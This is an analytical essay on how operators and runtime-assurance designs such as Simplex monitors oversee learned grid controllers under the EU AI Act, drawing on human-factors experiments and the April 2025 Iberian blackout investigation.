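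The hardest problem is that the fallback controller may inherit a state from which it can't recover. Let x be the number of percentage points by which the voltage exceeds its target. Suppose that, left alone, the excess grows by 20 per cent a minute, because high voltage makes some equipment disconnect and so pushes the voltage up further. The fallback can remove at most one point a minute, so a minute later the excess is

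x′ = 1.2x − 1

This is smaller than x only if x is below 5, so the fallback can bring the system back only from values of x below 5. Control engineers call the set of conditions from which a controller can recover a system the controller's "region of attraction".

The learned controller also coordinates the solar parks and can remove two points a minute, so it can correct an excess of up to 10 points. At an excess of 7, a properly working learned controller can still bring the voltage down, but the fallback can't. An operator who mistakes the controller for the cause and presses STOP would turn a recoverable disturbance into a failure.

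If a faulty controller uses the same strength to add two points a minute instead of removing them, an excess that starts at zero grows to 2 points after one minute, 4.4 after two and about 7.3 after three. It leaves the fallback's region during the third minute, so an operator who needs three minutes could not guarantee a safe stop even if the voltage was exactly on target when the fault began.

The provider can give the operator more time by limiting what the controller may do. With a limit of half a point a minute, the excess would stay below 5 for six minutes. But the controller could then correct only excesses below 2.5 points, so the company would lose much of the benefit it bought the controller for. This trade-off is easy to miss if one team tunes performance and another designs the stop button.

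### A monitor that can take over

The Simplex architecture, an established design in control engineering, automates the handover. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first proposed the design for testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment and for updating software while the equipment ran. They now also use it with learned controllers. The wider practice of checking and limiting a system while it operates is called runtime assurance.

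This design lets engineers verify only the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them, which can all be much simpler than the learned controller, instead of proving the controller itself safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of protection because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet possible.

In the voltage example, a monitor that checks once a minute has to allow for the worst the learned controller could do before the next check. It must switch to the fallback by the time the excess reaches 2.5, only halfway to the edge of the fallback's region, because the excess could grow to 1.2 × 2.5 + 2 = 5 within that minute. A monitor that checked every second could wait much longer before switching, so it would interrupt a controller that is working properly less often.

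Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address the same constraint for mobile robots that follow a path. They prepare several fallback controllers in advance. While the robot runs, their system calculates a safe region for the current conditions and chooses a suitable fallback. It stayed safe when they injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. Safety filters, which correct individual commands instead of switching controllers, can chatter, or flicker back and forth between corrections. A regional grid has far more variables than a robot on a path, so calculating a reliable safe region for it would be much harder.

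The monitor and the fallback also need to fail independently of the learned controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copying a component gives little protection against design faults that all the copies share, and recommends different algorithms or sensors. *GURU* (2026) reports that nuclear engineers worry most about software faults common to every identical copy, and use diverse designs to guard against them. On the regional grid, if the monitor relied on the drifting sensor, it would leave the controller in charge, and a fallback using the same sensor would repeat the error.

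### Oversight or robustness?

A provider might offer a Simplex design to meet Article 14(3), which allows oversight measures the provider builds into the system. Recital 73, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, partly supports this. It calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override and for a system that responds to the human operator. A limit on how fast the controller may change the voltage fits the description of built-in constraints well.

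But Simplex fits Article 15 better. The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75, also in the Future of Life Institute's copy, gives the example of a mechanism, much like a Simplex monitor, that safely interrupts the system when it detects certain anomalies or the system leaves predetermined boundaries.

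The wording of Article 14 supports this view, since it requires that natural persons, not just an automatic monitor, can oversee the system. Human oversight is also meant to add protection against faults that automatic measures cannot handle. A provider that relied on Simplex alone would leave the operator without the abilities listed in Article 14(4), but a stop button cannot protect against a failure that lasts 1.6 seconds.

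Some parts of a Simplex design serve human oversight and belong under Article 14(3). The operator could trigger the fallback by hand, see why the monitor switched to it, tighten the limits before a storm, and decide when the learned controller may resume. Sharma and Pursiainen cite two international documents that make a similar division. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers observing a system and transferring control of it.

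Article 15 says that robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, so not every provider has to install a fallback controller. A provider that built a grid controller without one would still have to explain how the system was otherwise as resilient as possible.

The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish agency, combines the two approaches by having the system alert the people responsible and then shut itself down if nobody replies within a time established as safe. This is sensible for a reservoir, where the provider could set the wait at an hour. On a grid, the system would have to hand over control rather than just shut down, and there might be no safe waiting time. AESIA gives no figure for the wait. In its guide to human oversight, it asks for a mechanism for "immediate deactivation" and a plan for continuing the service, but does not define a safe state. AESIA (2025) intends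 to revise its guides to reflect the 2026 amendments and could add a definition then.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Automatic protection leaves people with the failures that engineers could not anticipate. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, saw this as an irony of automation. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, then leave operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. They also expect operators to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work demands more skill than usual.

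But automation takes away the practice that maintains that skill. An operator who once adjusted voltages by hand but has spent five years watching software do it may overcorrect and make the voltage swing. The operator also knows less about the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over a grid in nine minutes does not have that time.

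Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can record numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a failure by correcting for it until the failure is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

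A controller can follow both that advice and AESIA's recommendation that AI systems fail in graceful or benign ways, despite their apparent conflict, by limiting the physical damage smoothly and announcing the fault clearly. A voltage controller that gradually compensated for a bad sensor without telling anyone would do only the first.

One reply to Bainbridge is to change the operator's job, since alarms can take over the watching and a Simplex monitor can take over the fastest decisions. This reply accepts much of her argument, because she recommended automatic alarms and automatic shutdown herself. But the operator still has to deal with the grid after the monitor hands over to the fallback, and then find out why it happened. If the monitor does this twice a year, the operator gets only two chances a year to deal with a grid in that condition.

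In the more optimistic *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people should keep authority over crises because they are better than AI at interpreting unfamiliar situations and improvising. They accept that stress and too much information impair judgement, and rely on simulators and exercises to compensate. Bainbridge also favoured simulators, but warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Training can therefore teach general problem-solving strategies, but not the right response to every failure.

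A third dispute concerns whether people can check a computer's decisions. Bainbridge thought that if operators must monitor those decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. That would exclude the voltage controller's opaque rule, which Article 13 probably permits. A defender of the controller could reply that operators need to judge only its results. They can do that when they have an independent standard, such as the voltage at neighbouring substations. It is harder when the controller weighs hundreds of readings to find a cheaper setting, because the operator may be unable to tell a clever choice from a bad one.

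Most of Bainbridge's examples come from process plants and aircraft, and many of her operators had once controlled the process by hand. She also acknowledged that frequent alarms would give operators plenty of practice. Modern grid operators who switch lines and direct repairs throughout a shift may therefore keep more of their skill than her account suggests. Newer operators who have never controlled voltage by hand may have less skill to begin with. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a software engineer's essay, extends her argument to office workers who monitor AI agents and could lose practice in the same way.

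Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to artificially increase the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. AESIA largely avoids this problem by proposing a mode that produces deliberate errors only in test environments, where the company can see whether its staff catch them.

### Counting alarms

Alarm management shows that engineers can attach numbers to at least some conditions for good oversight. The best-known limits come from Publication 191 of EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note from a British professional body, compares them with actual rates gathered by the software firm Matrikon:

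| Measure | EEMUA limit | Oil and gas | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Peak alarms per ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 350 |
| Alarms permanently on | 9 | 50 | 65 |

The power figures are not quite consistent, since 2,000 alarms a day would be about 14 every ten minutes, but both averages are far above the limit. According to the Energy Institute, operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute will quickly abandon the alarm list in an emergency and look for another way to solve the problem.

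The limits in the table come from an older edition of EEMUA's *Publication 191*, which has since been replaced by a fourth edition (2024). *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), gives a comparable threshold, describing more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers how companies design and manage alarms throughout a plant. It was written for process plants, so a gas terminal could apply it more directly than a traffic control centre.

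None of these documents creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but a provider could use their limits in its own tests. If the voltage controller adds three alarms every ten minutes to a desk that already receives eight, the operator's average load exceeds the threshold for an alarm flood. The provider might then combine related alarms or raise one only when neighbouring sensors disagree. An authority could use the logs to check the result without judging anybody's state of mind.

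The limits also help assess proposals for more human involvement. AESIA usually recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many. A controller that acts once a minute would need 480 approvals in an eight-hour shift, ten times EEMUA's limit on the average alarm rate. An approval may take less thought than an alarm, but at that rate an operator would soon approve actions out of habit.

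A low alarm rate does not prove that oversight works, because a provider could meet every limit by deleting alarms, including the one that would have revealed the drifting sensor. The average is also weak evidence that each alarm is clear and arrives early enough for the operator to act.

### The operator's part of the calculation

Engineers also quantify how much an operator's response reduces risk. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm that depends on a person's response as a low-integrity safety function if it cuts the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten, which corresponds to failing at least once in every ten times it is needed. A company that claims a larger reduction must treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a more demanding standard. Operators who succeeded in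 77 per cent of runs, as in the worked example for the trial, would cut the risk by a factor of only about four.

HSE expressly leaves open how reliably a company should assume an operator will perform a task. Engineers can calculate how fast a frequency falls or a reservoir empties, and measure how long a stop command takes, but they cannot use the same equations to work out how long a particular person will take to notice that one sensor's reading differs from those of nearby sensors.

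An average response time is not enough to show that operators can stop the voltage controller in time. Even if they took six minutes on average, with nine minutes available, one in five might take twelve, and some might never notice the fault. A year of faultless operation could make operators slower to respond. A recent false alarm could make them quicker to press STOP, even when the fallback controller could not control the voltage adequately. Measuring these effects requires observing people at work or in experiments.

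## Experiments on people supervising automation

The most direct test of Article 14 would be to make a learned controller fail while working operators supervise it, and record whether they notice, understand the problem and stop the controller in time. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for an infrastructure control room. Researchers have tested parts of the task, though, and have covered some of the abilities in Article 14(4) much better than others.

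### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

The closest match comes from an EU research project, Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes how 92 volunteers, with an average age of 25, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were staff who knew the process.

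The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and alarms that all looked alike. The second had alarms coloured by priority, the third could also read the procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI support system as well. This system detected faults early, warned of the consequences and showed a short procedure that changed with the state of the plant. It combined a probability model, built from expert knowledge and the plant's physics, with software that had learned by trial and error to suggest exact settings (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*).

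Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to switch a nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to start a slow backup while adjusting a pump. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and for 18 minutes the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating.

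The first fault is the most relevant to Article 14, because the participant had to take over from an automatic controller that had failed. But that controller was conventional. The AI system was there to help the participant, and Abbas and colleagues treated its suggested settings as optimal. The experiment therefore measured how well AI helps people deal with another system's failure, and no participant had to catch a mistake by the AI.

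Amazu and colleagues analysed results from 87 participants. In the two simpler faults, the group with AI support reacted sooner, restored the tank pressure faster and had fewer alarms than the group with on-screen procedures alone. The p-values for reaction and recovery times were below 0.001, meaning that differences at least that large would occur less than 0.1% of the time if the support had no effect. In the alarm flood, which was the hardest situation, the AI group acknowledged more alarms, but the groups did not differ significantly on any other measure.

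Working faster did not clearly prevent errors either. Participants made an error if they failed to recover the tank pressure or let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm. These are the p-values for the difference in error rates between each group and the group that lacked only that form of support:

| Support added | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fails, with alarm flood |
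|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm colours | 1 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| On-screen procedures | 1 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| AI support | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |

Only the alarm colours reduced errors significantly, and only in the alarm flood, where they also helped participants keep the reactor under control for longer. An ordinary improvement to the alarm list may therefore have done more for safety than the AI. However, the colours' apparent benefit could be due to chance, because the researchers ran 31 tests to compare the first two groups, and chance alone would produce one or two p-values below 0.05. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the AI group's faster reactions.

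The AI may also have prevented some errors that the study was too small to detect. With 21 people in each of two groups, the share making errors would have to fall from, say, 50 per cent to about 13 per cent for researchers to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. The p-values do not show the size of a difference, so a grid company could not use them to work out how many seconds such a tool would save.

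### Faster work, lower awareness

Abbas and colleagues analysed data from eye-tracking glasses worn by 47 participants in the same experiment, so their results offer little independent confirmation. During the critical alarm, participants with AI support looked mainly at its suggestion and at the controls they had to adjust, and less at the procedure. They worked faster than participants without it, but the plant ended up in much the same condition in both groups.

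Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that AI support increased situational awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, but their detailed results show lower awareness in the AI group. The difference was statistically significant when researchers questioned participants during the task, but not when participants rated their own awareness afterwards. People may therefore be poor judges of how much they have lost track of a process, which is a problem for any company that checks oversight by asking operators for their own assessment.

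Within the AI group, participants who followed the suggested settings more closely recovered the plant faster and showed better awareness. This is only a correlation, and the suggestions were correct. Careful and credulous operators both do well by following correct advice, so the experiment could not distinguish between them.

*Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared physical signs of effort in 41 participants with and without AI support. Those with AI support had pupils about 8 per cent smaller during the critical alarm (p = 0.003), but heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. The researchers interpret the smaller pupils as a sign of lower mental load, though Abbas and colleagues mention that participants with AI may have found the task less engaging. Pupil size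 alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and the difference matters for oversight because spare mental capacity helps an operator catch a failing controller, while loss of interest makes this harder.

The participants' preferences are not much of a guide either. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group with coloured alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly higher than the other groups rated theirs, even though the AI group was faster on the simpler faults.

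### Few results from working operators

A more realistic test could come from AI4REALNET, an EU project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. By September 2025, the partners had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report published on CORDIS, the EU's research portal. They had also written software that simulates failures and cyberattacks, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. The report contains no results from operators.

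Bessa, the project's coordinator, planned to bring the software together at RTE, the French transmission company, in April 2026 (*AINETUS*, 2026). The partners are also developing a way to predict when an AI agent will fail. If it works, operators would no longer have to notice failures unaided, but they would have to trust the prediction. The project runs until March 2027, so its main results could arrive before the high-risk rules apply to infrastructure.

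*User experience evaluation of an AI-based decision-support tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation with users of software that helps grid operators deal with overloaded lines. The paper is listed among the outputs on CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* page. User experience matters because operators will ignore a tool they find awkward, but operators who like a tool can still miss its mistakes.

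Researchers can test experienced grid operators under realistic conditions. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes a study in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, with 16 consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. The researchers sought participants with substantial expertise in control-room procedures and studied how they used a machine-learning tool's advice on possible equipment failures. Because of pandemic restrictions, they observed participants singly instead of in teams, which resembles a night shift with one person at the desk.

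*ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Europe's Rail, 2026) covers a form of automatic train operation in which a driver remains in the cab. The researchers combined a simulation involving several kinds of staff with expert opinion, task analysis and a passenger survey. They studied the effect of automation on the whole railway, which is much broader than whether a traffic controller could stop a failing system.

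*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes putting AI agents through a simulator course that a regulator has certified for trainee controllers, with expert instructors helping to assess them. This is a good way to test whether the AI can do the job, but it provides little evidence about supervision, because an instructor marking a candidate expects mistakes and looks for them, while a supervisor on an ordinary shift has no particular reason to.

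In European trials, 36 working air traffic controllers also tried out advice from machine-learning systems. Researchers varied how closely the advice matched each controller's own style and how much the display explained. Controllers tended to respond better to advice that kept aircraft about as far apart as they would have done themselves. Such matching may help a good system gain acceptance, but it could also make some errors harder to catch. For example, an operator who believed the drifting sensor would raise the voltage just as the automated controller does, and so might not notice the mistake.

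### Noticing a failure when everything usually works

Psychologists have studied people's ability to supervise automation for decades. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris found that after an automated adviser failed, people took longer to make decisions if it had been deciding for them than if they had been working by hand. They called this the out-of-the-loop problem. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that Endsley and Kiris mainly meant a loop of information. People performed badly because they had lost track of the situation, even if they still had every control they needed.

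A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that as automation took over more of a task, people did better in routine operation and had less to do, but coped worse when the automation failed. The most harmful change was from automation that provided information to automation that chose what to do. On this evidence, an operator should find it easier to catch the mistakes of a tool that highlights unusual voltages than those of a controller that also corrects the voltages.

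*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) complicates that conclusion. In the experiment, 192 people watched simulated air traffic for aircraft on conflicting paths. Some had a highlighter, which marked conflicts and near misses but left participants to resolve the conflicts. Others had a resolver, which resolved conflicts by itself, or both tools. The automation failed only once for each participant, which is much closer to real life than a fault every few minutes.

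| Tools provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver | Resolver | Baseline |
| Highlighter and resolver | Resolver only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighter and resolver | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighter | Highlighter | 42 percentage points higher |

The simpler tool was therefore safer only while it worked. When it failed, people missed far more, apparently because they had come to rely on the highlighting to tell them where to look. Bowden and colleagues show that the earlier trade-off depends on which part of the automation fails, though they do not overturn it. A provider cannot assume that an advisory tool needs less oversight than a controller that acts alone.

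The drifting sensor on the regional grid could lead to the situation in either of the middle two rows. If an alarm compares neighbouring sensors, it can still work when the controller goes wrong, and the operator is more likely to notice the problem. If the alarm uses the same faulty reading as the controller, both fail, and the operator may be worse off than with no alarm at all. Engineers recommend independent monitors for technical reasons, and this experiment provides a psychological reason as well.

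With a working highlighter, people also detected the resolver's failure 23.6 seconds faster. That helps little when the operator has nine minutes to stop a voltage controller, and not at all when the grid frequency collapses in two seconds. The change in missed failures matters more, because extra time doesn't help an operator who never notices the fault.

Mancuso (2025) likewise describes lower levels of automation as better for awareness but more demanding. Mancuso cites the chemical-plant experiment as part of the evidence for this, so it adds less independent support than it might seem to.

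### Understanding the system and understanding the error

Article 13 and two of the abilities in Article 14(4) assume that people supervise a system better if they understand it and can interpret its output. The best-known evidence against this comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who in 2021 asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how a simple model calculated its prices were better at predicting the model's estimates but worse at spotting its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra information distracted them from the apartment's unusual features.

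Transparency did help in a simulated air traffic task with 16 participants, who had to accept or reject automated advice that sometimes relied on wrong aircraft positions. One version of the display let them link each restriction on an aircraft's path to the neighbouring aircraft that caused it, and compare that aircraft's position with the radar picture. In complex traffic, this significantly improved how well they detected and diagnosed the faults. All 16 already knew the display and the basic task, but none was a professional controller.

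Of the many differences between the two experiments, one seems especially important for a control room. The apartment model's explanation showed how the model had turned its inputs into a price, while the air traffic display also helped people check the inputs against other information. The voltage controller's WHY button works like the apartment model's explanation, whereas a screen with neighbouring readings gives the operator something to check the controller's inputs against.

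An operator also has to think to ask for an explanation. Someone who would have raised the voltage anyway has little reason to press WHY, so an explanation shown only on request may go unseen during the kind of fault it could reveal.

### Resisting wrong advice

The chemical-plant participants never had to reject bad advice, so the main evidence on whether people can do so comes from office work. In 2025, the EU's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions using AI recommendations. They followed discriminatory recommendations about as readily as fair ones. Their oversight therefore did little to correct the AI's bias, which legislators hope human oversight will do.

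A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Wilson and colleagues summarise, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It covered more than a hundred studies. Combining people and AI reduced performance on decision-making tasks and improved it on tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people, and to improve it when the AI was not.

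A better model can improve the joint result of people and AI even as that result falls further below what the AI achieves alone, so the comparison does not support Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that better models may lead to worse outcomes. Suppose people make 70 per cent of decisions correctly, an AI makes 90 per cent correctly, and the two together make 85 per cent correctly, a loss of 5 points against the AI alone. If a better model reaches 95 per cent alone and 88 per cent with people, the loss grows to 7 points, but the joint result improves by 3 points.

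Average accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight in a control room. An operator who occasionally overrides a good voltage setting makes the grid slightly less efficient, but if the same operator prevents one serious overvoltage in ten years, the company may accept the lower average quality of the settings. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence against approving every command by hand than against having someone who can intervene in an emergency.

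None of these experiments tested the effect of making people aware of automation bias, the measure the Act comes closest to prescribing. In a simple trial, researchers could warn half the operators about over-reliance and then give all of them the same mix of good and bad advice. If both groups accepted bad recommendations equally often, a warning on the start screen would be hard to defend as an oversight measure.

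### Overriding is not the same as stopping

In the first chemical-plant fault, participants had to override the automation by taking the nitrogen valve out of automatic mode, and AI support made them do this sooner. In the alarm flood, participants also had to switch a cooling control to manual, but the AI group was not significantly faster. An override can therefore be quick when the problem is clear and the procedure is familiar, but that advantage may disappear when an operator has dozens of alarms to sort through.

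No good experiment has tested people's ability to stop a learned controller. The chemical-plant participants replaced one automatic setting with a manual one, guided by an alarm and a written procedure. Bowden and colleagues measured how many people detected a failure and how quickly, which comes before stopping the system. Neither experiment required anyone to shut down a learned system without a clear alarm, hand the process to a weaker fallback controller and leave the process in a safe state.

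That decision is difficult because stopping the system can be a mistake. An operator who controls a valve by hand for a few minutes can usually return it to automatic without much harm, but stopping the voltage controller during a real disturbance could push the grid beyond what its fallback can correct. In the chemical-plant experiment, every scenario contained a fault, so participants never faced the consequences of taking over from a controller that was working properly.

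Faults are much rarer in real control rooms. A desk with three shifts a day has 1,095 shifts a year. If operators wrongly suspect the controller on 1 per cent of them, and stop it each time, they will stop it needlessly about 11 times a year. If the controller also has one dangerous fault a year and they always catch it, about 11 of the year's 12 stops will be mistakes. Managers may then discourage stopping, and operators may wait for more evidence the next time. An experiment with a fault in every session cannot reveal this hesitation.

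### Students and trained operators

A grid company could reasonably object that none of these experiments tested people like its staff. Most of the chemical-plant participants were students, and people judging loans or apartment prices lack an operator's training and instruments. Grid operators know that voltages at neighbouring substations normally move together. They can phone colleagues and see the effect of a command within minutes, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake.

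This objection is strongest against the office experiments. A loan officer who receives a discriminatory recommendation sees one applicant at a time and may be unable to recognise the pattern, whereas an operator with an independent voltage reading can check the controller against it. The rate at which professionals in the lending experiment accepted bad advice is therefore not a reliable guide to how often trained operators would accept bad commands.

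The argument that experts would do better is weaker where the experiment removed information that experts also need. Knowledge of power systems does not help an operator notice a faulty sensor if the screen shows only that sensor. Long experience also gives operators little practice with a fault that occurs once in several years, as Bainbridge had already noted. The participants in the lending and hiring experiments were experienced professionals in their fields, and they still followed unfair recommendations.

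Expertise could even make some failures harder to notice. An operator who has watched the voltage controller work correctly for a year may trust it more than a student who has just encountered it. These experiments are therefore best used to predict which designs will cause trouble, such as an alarm that shares a sensor with the controller. Their exact figures are much less likely to hold for a grid, so a provider should not use Bowden and colleagues' 42 points in a grid risk calculation.

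Some features of the experiments probably make people look better at supervision than they would be at work. In the chemical-plant study, each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes, and in the two simpler ones the fault began 60 seconds after the start. The participants had just completed their training, knew researchers were watching, and could expect something to happen. An operator on a night shift may have to notice a drifting sensor after six quiet hours, with no reason to expect a fault.

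## Investigations of infrastructure failures

Investigators of real failures can study conditions that the experiments left out, such as trained operators working ordinary shifts and customers who lose their supply if something goes wrong. Four failures bear on Articles 13 and 14: the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada in August 2003, an Amazon cloud outage in October 2025 and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A learned controller was not central to any of the first three. The fourth involved learned driving software in robotaxis, not in a system that manages traffic.

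### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian grid collapsed because its voltage rose too high, which had never before blacked out a European power system. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Generators can do this automatically, and operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power in fixed steps.

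Spanish rules required most wind and solar plants to keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while generating 100 megawatts (MW) would absorb only 10 units at 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, notes that almost all other grids with a lot of renewable power gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago.

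The main investigators were a panel of 49 experts from grid companies, regional coordination centres and regulators. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), two experts from companies unaffected by the blackout led the panel, though the Spanish and Portuguese grid companies also had members. The times below come from the panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026); Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page final report; and *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) by Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid.

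| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A strong oscillation starts and lasts nearly five minutes |
| 12:19 | A second kind of oscillation starts and lasts about three minutes |
| 12:22 | Voltage begins to rise; operators start reconnecting reactors |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to climb quickly |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
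| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces start to disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rapid rise and the first of these disconnections, and another 27 seconds before the collapse. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and disconnected more plants. By 12:33:16 operators hardly had time to read an alarm, because the grid lost synchronism with Europe about three seconds later.

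The voltage readings on the transmission grid would not have made the danger obvious to an operator either. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the voltage on the transmission side of the Granada transformer was 417.9 kilovolts (kV) when the transformer disconnected. That is below both the usual European limit of 420 kV and the 435 kV that Spain allowed. Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage was too high only on the other side of the transformer, in the network that connects the power plants, because the transformer was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier.

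According to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a passage of the final report, the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds. The official incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the grid failed before the scale would have counted one.

Operators had unused equipment that could have helped. At 12:32 they had connected about 58 per cent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, and the panel concluded that they could not have connected the rest in time, because each needed a decision and a manual command. Operators had disconnected some of the idle reactors shortly before because the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. Bialek (2026) adds that the transformers which adjust voltage automatically have dead zones and delays to prevent needless operations. These make an ordinary transformer controller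 predictable, but they also slow its response.

The emergency defences worked as designed but still failed. Relays disconnected customers as the frequency fell, which is the right response to a shortage of generation. But disconnecting customers also raises voltage, and Red Eléctrica believes this spread the voltage problem to the north of the country. The panel's simulations suggest that more inertia would not have kept the Iberian grid synchronised with the rest of Europe.

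One of the panel's main recommendations was therefore to switch reactors automatically. EPRI reports that RTE, the French grid company, already does this with about half of its comparable equipment, and that in Sweden in 2022 automatic controllers switched 35 devices in quick succession during a seven-second fault. The investigators wanted faster equipment for the last ninety seconds, and the human oversight required by Article 14 would not have replaced it. An operator could oversee such equipment only by setting its limits in advance and checking afterwards what it had done.

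### The half hour before

The operators had more influence over the state of the grid before 12:32. At 12:03, the voltage began to swing about 0.6 times a second, by up to 30 kV in the worst-affected places. Red Eléctrica later traced the swings to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz. It thinks the likely cause was a fault in the plant's own control system, which the plant's owner still had to clarify. There is no sign that the control system used machine learning.

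The operators could see the swings but apparently not where they came from. Red Eléctrica identified the plant in its later analysis. EPRI understands that Spain's high-speed measuring devices are on important transmission lines and not at power plants, which makes a source harder to find. When EPRI ran data from 74 measuring points through software that locates oscillations, the result pointed to the area around Mérida, in the same province as the plant. EPRI treats this result as only a rough indication, but it is useful support for Red Eléctrica's finding because EPRI did the work for Iberdrola and Endesa, power companies whose interests differ from Red Eléctrica's.

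The operators did not know what was causing the oscillation, so they tried to damp it. They connected extra lines, cut exports to France by 800 MW and put the direct-current link to France on constant power. They also disconnected shunt reactors, because the oscillation had lowered the average voltage. It returned at 12:16, and a slower one followed at 12:19, so they took more of the same measures. These measures followed an agreed procedure, but lightly loaded lines and fewer reactors both raise the voltage. Red Eléctrica also used price to choose which plants should cut output. Most were solar plants in the south, which absorbed less reactive power as they generated less.

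At 12:22 the voltage started to rise and the operators began reconnecting shunt reactors. They also decided that the south needed more generators able to control voltage, and chose a gas plant that could start in an hour and a half and was due to reach its minimum output at 14:00. To have it running by 12:32, they would have had to request it by about 11:02, when they had seen only small oscillations and some unusual voltage changes.

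On the morning of the blackout, the first significant voltage variations came at 10:30, and shortly after 11:00 a rapid voltage rise disconnected two railway transformers. Red Eléctrica calls this a prelude to the later failures, but says that nothing significant happened before noon and that no sign then could have predicted the blackout. EPRI, however, says that operators elsewhere typically respond to such conditions by starting generators that can steady the grid, usually hydroelectric ones because they start fast. It also notes that the public investigation reports it reviewed do not explain why nobody did so in Spain.

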